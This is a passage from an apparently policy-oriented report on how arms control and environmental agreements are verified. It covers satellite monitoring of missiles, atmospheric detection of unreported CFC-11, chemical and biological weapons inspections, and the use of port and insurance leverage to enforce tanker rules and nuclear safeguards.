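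The problem that divided negotiators in 1963 has therefore returned at a much lower yield. A 10-kiloton test would be easy to detect from far away, but a test of a few hundred tons in an underground cavity may produce a signal so weak that confirming it requires an on-site inspection.

### Counting silos from orbit

Building a silo for a long-range missile takes months and leaves a large hole that satellites can photograph. By the early 1970s, both superpowers could count each other's silos in satellite photographs.

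In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that relied on each side monitoring the other from outside its territory. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the interim SALT I agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both used the phrase "national technical means of verification", which according to SIPRI the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty introduced. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide things from them.

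In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, so its written promise 12 years later to leave spy satellites alone was a considerable change. Even observation from outside took a little cooperation, because a satellite is useless if the other side blinds it or covers every building site with a roof.

SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count them, but nobody could tell from orbit how many warheads a missile carried. If a country with 100 silos replaced its single-warhead missiles with ones that carried 10 each, it would go from 100 warheads to 1,000, and the satellite photographs would hardly change. The United States and the Soviet Union were both fitting several warheads to each missile, and SALT I did nothing to stop this.

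Later treaties dealt with warheads indirectly. Under START I, each type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had carried in tests, so every Soviet SS-18 counted as 10. New START let inspectors count the objects on the front end of selected missiles. Warheads in storage remained outside all these limits because, as Gottemoeller explains, neither government would let foreign inspectors into its warhead facilities.

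Governments that verify treaties from outside tend to limit what they can see, which may not be what they fear most. Daley sees data centres as attractive to limit for a similar reason, since outsiders can see their buildings and power supplies, though not what they compute.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Today, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026), and nothing has replaced it. The two countries can still photograph each other's silos, but they have lost the treaty's data exchanges, notifications and ban on interfering with satellites.

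### The ozone layer and the unreported CFC-11

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It provided for research and sharing information but required no cuts in CFC use. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months later, so the convention can't have been a response to it. The discovery may have helped the next round of talks. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which initially required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out, with developing countries due to finish by 2010.

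Under the protocol, each government tells a secretariat every year how much of each substance it has produced, imported and exported, and no international inspectors visit factories to check. According to these reports, world production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been close to zero since 2006.

Scientists had been measuring CFCs at remote stations since the 1970s. CFC-11 survives for about 50 years and spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can track the world total from a few stations and estimate emissions by subtraction. If sunlight destroys 100 units in a year but the total falls by only 40, factories and old equipment must have released 60.

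Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and about half as fast after that. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about 25%.

This didn't immediately prove that anyone was cheating, because old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades and changes in high-altitude air movements can affect the measurements. The team calculated that changes in air movements might account for up to half of the apparent rise. Leaks from old stocks didn't seem to explain the rest, so unreported production was the most likely cause. Other pollutants that reached a station in Hawaii along with the CFC-11 suggested a source in eastern Asia.

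Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations on South Korean and Japanese islands downwind of China to narrow down the source of the rise in emissions. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team found no comparable increase elsewhere, but large parts of the world had no stations close enough to detect one.

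Identifying the users of CFC-11 required people on the ground. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces had acknowledged using the chemical to make foam. China increased its inspections and reported closing illegal producers.

Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka's team estimated in a second paper, published in 2021, that the global total dropped by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to its 2008–2012 average. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that emissions from eastern China had returned to about their pre-2013 level.

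The scientists had set up these networks to study the atmosphere, and no treaty had assigned them to check governments' reports. Their independence helped, because several countries ran stations and the researchers published their methods, so China didn't have to trust an American intelligence agency. The protocol's self-reporting turned out to be much stronger than its text suggests, because the reports could be compared with atmospheric measurements.

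But this arrangement was slow, and it depended on luck. Emissions began to rise around 2012, and the first paper on the increase appeared in 2018. Scientists could identify the region because two stations happened to be downwind of it. If there had been no stations near the factories, scientists would still have known that someone was making CFC-11 but might not have known where. Governments have since begun to study where new stations could fill the gaps.

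It also mattered that the evidence pointed to companies breaking Chinese law, because the Chinese government could shut them down without admitting that it had broken a promise itself. A government running the factories as a secret programme would have had more reason to dispute the measurements, as China has done over Lop Nur.

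## Inspecting dual-use industry: chemical and biological weapons compared

When satellites and sensors can't detect a violation, inspectors have to visit the site. Governments have accepted this when inspectors could check compliance without learning unrelated secrets. At Votkinsk, an X-ray scanner at one factory gate was enough. A whole civilian industry is harder to inspect because its plants are dual-use, meaning they have both permitted civilian uses and prohibited military ones, and because their owners have trade secrets.

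Governments have faced this problem with two similar kinds of weapons, chemical and biological, and got opposite results. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit factories around the world. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them collapsed in 2001.

### Two features of dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look for the explanation in the technology. (Vaynman also helped develop the model of floors and ceilings described earlier.) Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use explains little by itself. Vaynman and Volpe distinguish two features that vary between technologies.

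Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether weapons and civilian products develop along separate paths, how armed forces deploy the weapons, and how fast a civilian plant could switch to making weapons. A battleship looks nothing like a freighter, but the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need more access.

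Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. A nuclear plant is separate from most other industry, so its inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian drone factory might learn about commercial power systems, other military drones and how many drones the country could build in a war.

In the earlier model, poor distinguishability raises the level of detection an agreement needs (the floor), and high integration lowers the level of access a government can risk (the ceiling).

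| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: close inspection of a narrow range of activities | Drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology since 1953: a "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into these categories, counting some twice because the technology had changed, which gave 29 cases. In 1964, for example, the United States wanted to inspect Soviet civilian launch sites as part of a missile freeze, because the same rockets carried satellites and warheads. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, its missiles sat in silos and looked quite different from its space rockets, and the United States stopped asking. This change, along with better satellites, therefore helps explain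 why SALT I could do without inspectors.

Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

### The Geneva Protocol, a ban on use alone

In April 1915 the German army released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, and both sides went on using gas until the war ended. Gas killed about 90,000 people and injured more than a million. In June 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans using poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war, but not making or storing them.

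Many governments, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, attached reservations under which they would observe the ban only towards other parties, and only until an enemy broke it. This turned the protocol into a promise not to use gas first, and it gave every major power a reason to keep a stock for retaliation. Keeping such a stock was legal, so an inspector who found one could not have reported a violation.

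Vaynman and Volpe see the narrow scope as a way to avoid the detection problem, since battlefield use is the easiest part of chemical warfare to observe. The two best-known violations support this view. In one, Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians from December 1935, although both countries were parties to the treaty, and the League of Nations soon heard about it. The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but it lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

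Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983. United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks in March 1984, but the Security Council didn't name Iraq as the attacker until 1986. Iraq kept using chemical weapons, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of people with them in the Kurdish town of Halabja. In both wars, other governments had evidence of the attacks and did little about it, so inspections wouldn't have solved the main problem.

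Germany and Britain both held large stocks of chemical weapons in the Second World War but didn't use them against each other, probably more because they feared retaliation than because of the Geneva Protocol.

### How the chemical treaty came to have inspectors

The disarmament conference in Geneva took up chemical and biological weapons together in 1968. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971. Generals considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable, whereas both superpowers had large chemical arsenals. The same governments were willing to ban biological weapons without verification, but not chemical weapons.

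The chemical talks made no progress on inspection for more than a decade. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft that included inspections at short notice, which the Soviet Union rejected. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections, and the United States began to worry about its own secrets, as it had in the INF talks. By 1991 the United States and three allies were proposing a version of the inspections that let the inspected country limit what inspectors saw.

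Meanwhile, from the late 1980s, more than a dozen governments ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants and reported the results to the conference. British officials also staged mock inspections of military sites, including sensitive ones. They found that a host could usually satisfy the inspectors and still protect unrelated secrets if the two sides negotiated access room by room.

The chemical industry helped too, although American chemical interests had lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol in 1926. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries backed a complete ban and offered to help design the inspections. Companies wanted to distance themselves from Iraq's gas attacks, which had relied on imported chemicals and equipment. They also wanted to protect their sales, because the treaty would restrict trade with countries that stayed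 out. The American industry's association later estimated that if the United States did not join, its members could lose up to $600 million a year.

The Iraqi attacks increased the pressure for a treaty, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the resistance. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, and it took effect in April 1997. A crisis had helped again, but this time work on an inspection system was already well advanced when the crisis came.

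### What inspectors check

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to guide where they look.

| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Main limits and checks |
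|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none | One tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, found in some inks | Limited | Yearly declarations; inspections at 48 hours' notice, lasting up to four days |
| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Large-scale | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year; inspections above 200 tonnes, lasting up to a day |

Countries must also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the declarations with what its inspectors find.

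In 2019 the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections, and about 5,000 sites were subject to inspection. At that rate inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years, although they go to the riskier Schedule 2 plants much more often. Routine inspections make it harder to misuse a declared factory but offer little chance of finding an undeclared one.

Challenge inspections were meant to close that gap. Any party may demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the host can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Inspectors must reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of entering the country, but the host has up to 108 hours to let them inside.

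During that time the two sides negotiate managed access. The host may cover equipment, shut down computers, and limit inspectors to a random sample of buildings. If inspectors choose 10 of a base's 50 buildings at random, they have a 20% chance of entering the one building that hides a violation, or about a 50% chance of entering at least one if the violation takes up three buildings. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way.

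Chemical analysis works on the same principle. Inspectors can set their instrument to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, which keeps the company's own recipes private. However, the instrument may then miss a weapon that isn't in the library.

In the treaty's first 28 years, no government requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it. The United States also weakened these inspections with a 1998 law that lets its president refuse one on national security grounds and bars samples from leaving the country. So managed access has long been used in factories and exercises, but it has never been tested on a hostile government with something to hide, which is the case negotiators designed it for.

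### Destruction, and what it left out

The treaty has worked best on the weapons that governments admitted having. They declared 72,304 tonnes, of which Russia and the United States held more than 90%. Inspectors watched the destruction. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, years after the extended 2012 deadline.

Syria shows how quickly governments can apply an inspection system that already exists. On 21 August 2013, sarin rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia and the United States agreed on a disarmament plan, and Syria joined the treaty. This disaster led to verification almost at once, with the first inspectors arriving 41 days after the attack. Syria agreed under threat, like the defeated countries discussed earlier, but threats alone wouldn't have produced trained inspectors and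 a rulebook in six weeks.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which international teams removed or destroyed, but the declaration was incomplete. Investigators later blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017 and for several attacks with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that is on none of the schedules. Russia used its veto to end the joint investigation that had assigned blame. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might need examining.

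Russia's case is more troubling for verification. In March 2018, less than six months after inspectors had confirmed that it had destroyed its declared stock, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The treaty banned the attack, but Novichok agents weren't on the schedules, so no factory had to declare them. Governments added several in 2019, but the following year someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not listed.

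In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) links them to the Salisbury agent and to the chemical believed to have killed Navalny in 2024. Industrial inspections aimed at military stockpiles were never likely to find the tiny amount of poison an assassin needs.

### The Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors

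The parties to the 1972 convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A party that suspects another may consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, which can investigate. Any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. Russia made the first complaint to the Council in 2022, alleging American weapons work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry.

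The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that also made civilian medicines, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States raised its suspicions but never took them to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

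Sverdlovsk was both a disaster and a sign of cheating, but it didn't lead to inspections. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year about laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but for decades most of them failed to submit it.

After a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, British and American experts visited four of its institutes in January 1991. They saw equipment and production capacity that they found very hard to explain by civilian work, but their hosts denied everything. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme the following year. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, and Russian teams toured plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s over access to military laboratories. Inspectors could find good reason to suspect a programme of that size, but they couldn't confirm or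 rule it out without the host's help.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The group examined 21 measures in 1992 and 1993, from satellite surveillance to sampling and continuous monitoring. It found that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could be useful, such as declarations backed by visits and interviews.

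Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and moved slowly. In a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the word "verification" was in brackets, the usual sign that governments hadn't agreed on it. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have visited randomly selected declared sites with two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much they could see. An investigation of a suspect facility would have needed a majority vote, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it.

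On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the proposed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that no redrafting would make it acceptable. Its negotiators argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats, would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, and would weaken export controls.

Inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive if detecting violations takes more access than companies can safely give. A visitor who gives two weeks' notice may well miss a hidden weapons project and still learn how a company grows a valuable strain. The United States was itself partly responsible for the weakness, however, because its negotiators had pressed for looser visits and fewer declarations.

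Two months after the rejection, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The attacks didn't change the American government's position, and in December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory. Congress had meanwhile greatly increased biodefence spending, which put more laboratories to work on dangerous organisms. This disaster probably made verification harder, because it left the country with more to hide and more activity that a rival could mistake for a weapons programme.

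### The talks in 2026

Governments didn't formally return to the subject until December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He didn't explain how the system would work. Software could plausibly compare publications, purchases and satellite images without anyone entering a laboratory, which would avoid part of the disclosure problem. But it would depend on the available data, and the convention requires governments to provide very little. Governments would also have to trust whoever built and ran the system.

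The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed that another group study verification. That group would consider compulsory declarations, visits and investigations, and ways to protect national security and company secrets. It would also receive the results of voluntary trials run with industry, much like those that preceded the chemical treaty.

Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) covers the August 2026 negotiations. Most delegations supported the draft, and by the end of the session they had agreed, at least informally, on more than 90% of the text. But every decision requires consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions, and the United States, 11 months after Trump's speech, questioned the words "legally-binding" in connection with verification. According to the United Nations' automatic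 transcript, the Dutch facilitator won agreement on the final day that the new group would discuss prohibited activities, quantities of agents and toxins, and equipment.

Export controls were harder to agree on. Countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge refusals to sell it, while exporters want to keep the final say. Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted a sentence on national export rules to mention the article of the convention that promises peaceful cooperation, but the United States, France, Germany and Japan opposed the reference. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) listed transfers among the issues that remained deeply contested.

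The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. Even if the delegates agree, the new group would report to a conference that CBW Events expects in 2032, 60 years after the convention was signed. If they fail, governments may turn to another forum. Some delegates have privately wondered whether one would work better, and Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice because investigating alleged use would fall within its remit. That would return the focus to use, the one violation that outsiders can usually see.

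### Technology or politics?

Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical weapons. An army that wants to fight with gas needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes of it, and inspectors can compare what enters a chemical plant with what leaves. Living agents multiply, much as AI models can be copied. Bacteria that double every half hour increase about a million-fold in 10 hours if nutrients last. A country can therefore destroy its stock before a visit and grow another from a small sample, so inspectors learn very little by counting what is in the freezer.

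Biological inspections also put commercial secrets at greater risk than chemical ones do. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a particular strain or the conditions in which it grows, and a swab could reveal the strain. Biodefence adds a problem with no close equivalent in an ordinary chemical factory. Researchers who test vaccines may need to handle the same organisms an attacker would use, so the difference between defence and offence can come down to quantity and purpose. Around 2000, a Pentagon project built a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to find out whether anyone would notice, and apparently nobody did.

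Vaynman and Volpe would expect the two treaties to differ, but this depends heavily on how they classify the technologies. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as specialised arms closely related to widespread civilian technology. Yet they class chemical technology as niche because of its small military role, and biotechnology since 1953 as highly integrated. This may be defensible, since armed forces also use biotechnology for vaccines and diagnosis. But if the two were put in the same category, the theory would no longer explain the difference between the treaties.

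They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their prediction that no agreement would emerge in the dead zone, because the convention has such serious verification problems. The absence of a treaty would have supported the prediction too, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against it.

Technology alone also can't explain the timing. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical technology the same way from 1850 to 2020, yet governments went from a ban on use in 1925 to compulsory factory inspections in 1993. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspectors, Iraq's attacks and the industry's change of side are more likely explanations. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology determines everything, and their theory is more useful for explaining the form of the chemical inspections, with their narrow lists and strong protection for trade secrets.

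Iraq also showed that inspectors can uncover a biological programme if they have enough access. In the mid-1990s UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in one year, far more than its hospitals could use, and couldn't account for much of it. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk, and in August, after Hussein Kamil defected, that it had filled weapons with them. The inspectors had powers that no government would grant voluntarily, though they detected the excess growth medium using trade records and simple arithmetic.

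The strongest evidence that politics mattered is that allies split over the protocol in 2001. Britain and other European countries also had large drug industries and biodefence laboratories, and they faced the same technical problems with inspecting biology, but they thought the protocol was worth having and the United States didn't. American officials wanted a good chance of catching a cheat, while the Europeans would accept making cheating riskier and more awkward. The dispute over export controls is about who may buy equipment, so better inspection methods wouldn't resolve it.

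Differences in technology probably explain why a biological inspection system would catch fewer violations and expose more secrets than the chemical one, but not why governments stopped trying to design one for 21 years. Before the chemical treaty, repeated trial inspections had shown companies and defence ministries what inspectors would see. There were fewer biological trials, and American industry and officials remained unconvinced. More biological trials would at least show how much of the remaining disagreement is about secrets.

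## Who has the leverage to insist on checks: oil tankers and nuclear safeguards

A third condition for verification is leverage, because a safe way to inspect doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to accept inspectors. American chemical companies accepted them partly to protect their sales. An actor that wants compliance checked has leverage when it controls something the checked party needs, such as a port, a fuel supply, insurance or a market, and can withhold it if that party refuses the checks.

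### Oil spills and oil dumping

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit rocks off Cornwall and spilled about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil. Two years later governments adopted conventions on intervention and liability. The first allowed a coastal state to act against a wreck on the high seas that endangered its shores (U.S. Naval Institute, 1976). The second made a tanker's owner liable for a spill even if nobody proved fault. It also relied on leverage, since its members had to make sure that any tanker entering their ports with more than 2,000 tons of oil was insured, whatever flag it flew.

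The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that tankers put about twice as much oil into the sea on purpose as by accident. After a delivery, about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, still clung to the tanks. The crew filled some of the tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others. Captains then pumped the oily water overboard because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it.

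Governments had limited dumping near coasts since 1954. The *Torrey Canyon* disaster added to the pressure for stricter rules, and in 1969 they agreed on three limits:

- within 50 miles of land, no discharge that leaves visible oil
- farther out, no more than 60 litres of oil per mile
- over a whole voyage, no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity.

The limits, which took effect in 1978, allowed a tanker that could carry 100,000 tons to release less than seven tons of oil instead of about 400. Governments also wrote them into MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships that they adopted in 1973 and revised in 1978.

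MARPOL also required owners to install segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing systems. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks by spraying them with the cargo itself, which leaves less oil behind.

The United States got these rules adopted largely by threatening to act alone. In 1972 Congress passed a law that threatened costly equipment requirements for every tanker using American ports. The following year a conference voted 30 to 7 to require segregated ballast tanks on large new tankers. After a series of accidents in American waters, President Carter proposed in 1977 to extend the requirement to all tankers. Only three states had ratified MARPOL by then. In 1978 a second conference compromised by letting owners of older ships choose crude oil washing instead. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*,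 attributes the stronger rules to a change of leader from Britain to the United States, which cared more about pollution and had more power over other governments.

### Mitchell's comparison

MARPOL thus contained two sets of rules against the same pollution. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), Mitchell compared how well shipowners obeyed each set. The same governments and companies were subject to both over the same period, so differences between countries can't explain any difference in compliance.

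The discharge limits looked more likely to succeed than the requirement for segregated ballast tanks. Governments had adopted the limits unanimously, the industry supported them, and crews could meet them by letting the oil and water separate in one tank and loading the next cargo on top of the oil. Segregated ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a new tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. They brought the owner no economic benefit, and several shipping nations had voted against requiring them.

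Yet almost every owner installed the equipment. Mitchell checked a register of large tankers in service at the end of 1991:

| Year built | Equipment required | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing | 94% |
| 1980–1982 | Segregated ballast tanks | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

The evidence on dumping is poorer. Oil companies surveyed discharges from 1972 to 1977 and found that their own tankers released about three times the future legal limit, while independent tankers, which made up two-thirds of the fleet, released about 30 times the limit. But the surveys stopped before the limit took effect. For later years, Mitchell cites two studies by the US National Academy of Sciences, which assumed that 50% of the world's tankers were breaking the voyage limit in 1981 and 15–20% in 1989. These figures are expert assumptions rather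 than counts. Compliance with the two sets of rules did differ, but the gap had probably narrowed a great deal by the end of the 1980s. The equipment may have helped, since a tanker with separate ballast tanks has less oily water to dump.

### Why owners installed the equipment

To catch a tanker dumping oil, a government had to patrol the sea, find a slick and work out which ship had left it. The voyage limit was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived to load oil with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly dumped the residue on the way. But only oil-exporting countries could make this check, and most of them cared little about pollution. A port that inspected tankers also risked losing business to a neighbour that didn't. One industry official told Mitchell there was no record of anyone using the voyage limit to prosecute a ship.

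If a government caught a ship discharging oil illegally on the high seas, it had to send the evidence to the flag state, the country where the owner had registered the ship. Flag states earned fees from owners, so they had little wish to drive them away. Fewer than 15% of these referrals ended in a fine. In their own waters, coastal states fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected, and the average fine never exceeded $7,000. If patrols noticed one illegal discharge in 10, the expected penalty would have been at most about $230 per discharge.

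The equipment rules applied when the owner needed other people's help. A new tanker needs a shipyard, an insurer, and a classification society, a private firm that certifies that ships meet technical standards. All three would know about missing ballast tanks before the ship sailed. A tanker making 10 voyages a year for 30 years could break the voyage limit 300 times, but its owner could break the equipment rule only once. Oil-importing countries could also inspect the ship and its certificate in port and detain it, without going through the flag state or a court.

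Cost savings explain part of the result. Crude oil washing saved about $9,000 per voyage, and owners of older tankers who could choose installed it on 89% of their ships, compared with 36% for segregated ballast tanks. Segregated ballast tanks are the better test because owners had no reason to buy them except the rule.

Mitchell doubts that American power alone could have produced near-universal compliance. The United States accounted for less than 5% of new tankers, less than 7% of registrations and less than 20% of oil imports. Owners could have met a purely American rule by equipping just enough ships to serve American ports. The threat of closing those ports was enough to get the international rule adopted, but near-universal compliance needed the shipyards, insurers and ports of many countries.

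Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give more of the credit to punishment. They argue that governments usually comply with treaties because most treaties ask for little beyond what they would have done anyway, and that more demanding promises need harsher penalties. In their model of a deal to cut tariffs, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of suspending it forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. On their reading, tanker owners bought the equipment because port officials could detain ships or turn them away.

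Downs and colleagues quote Mitchell's own estimate that each day of detention cost an owner about $20,000. At that rate, a ship would have to be detained for 250 days to match the $5 million cost of the ballast tanks, so an occasional short detention wouldn't have deterred owners much. Losing insurance and access to the main oil markets would have deterred them. Mitchell calls this prevention and Downs and colleagues call it enforcement, but both explanations depend on someone being able to deny the ship insurance and market access.

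The method may not work for other problems. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that the nature of a problem influences both the treaty governments write and how easily people can comply with it. For example, a few factories make the chemicals that destroy ozone, while millions of people could trade in endangered species. Tankers were more like the ozone case, because a small number of shipyards and classification societies served the whole fleet.

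### Port inspections after the *Amoco Cadiz*

On 2 March 1978, several European maritime authorities signed a memorandum in The Hague on standards aboard merchant ships. The date comes from the text of the memorandum's successor, reproduced by the legal database i-law. The Hague memorandum dealt mainly with seafarers' living and working conditions, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, an account by the international ports association IAPH.

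Two weeks later the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, published by Germany's shipping administration, attributes the accident to the steering failure, inadequate crew training and poor monitoring of the ship's condition. Public anger led governments to widen the planned inspections to cover safety and pollution. Fourteen European countries adopted the Paris Memorandum in January 1982, and it took effect that July. Each country promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships calling at its ports.

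Here a disaster did lead to checks, in less than four years. As with the hotline and the Chernobyl conventions, governments built on something they had already prepared, this time an inspection scheme. They also avoided the usual dispute over sovereignty, because inspectors worked in their own countries' ports and Liberia didn't have to admit them to its territory. A shipowner who disliked inspections could stay away from European ports, but few owners could afford to. Merchant ships hold few military secrets, and MARPOL exempts warships.

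The system has lasted, and governments have set up similar ones in eight other regions, from Latin America to the Persian Gulf. In 2025 the European scheme's members, which now include Canada, carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them and detained 688 ships, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. They also banned 19 ships from their ports. The detention rate rose from 4.03% in 2024 to 4.18%, the Paris MoU (2026) reported. It is hard to tell whether ships got worse or inspectors got better at choosing them, since officials deliberately pick ships with bad records. Asian and Pacific ports carried out 35,546 inspections, a record for their region, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, and their detention rate fell.

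Port inspectors have no power over a ship that doesn't need their ports. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia, many without Western insurance and some under false flags. The more governments restrict access to ports and insurance to enforce sanctions, the more reason the targets have to build a fleet that can do without either.

### Nuclear supplies with conditions

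Nuclear suppliers used similar leverage on governments. In the 1950s few countries could build a reactor or make its fuel. The United States and other suppliers sold both, but required buyers to use them peacefully and accept checks. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over the inspections. These checks, known as safeguards, are meant to detect whether a government is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency first applied them in 1959, to Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor.

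The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this commercial condition into a general rule. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. No member may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to it. In return, the treaty promises access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept safeguards, though they have offered some civilian plants for inspection.

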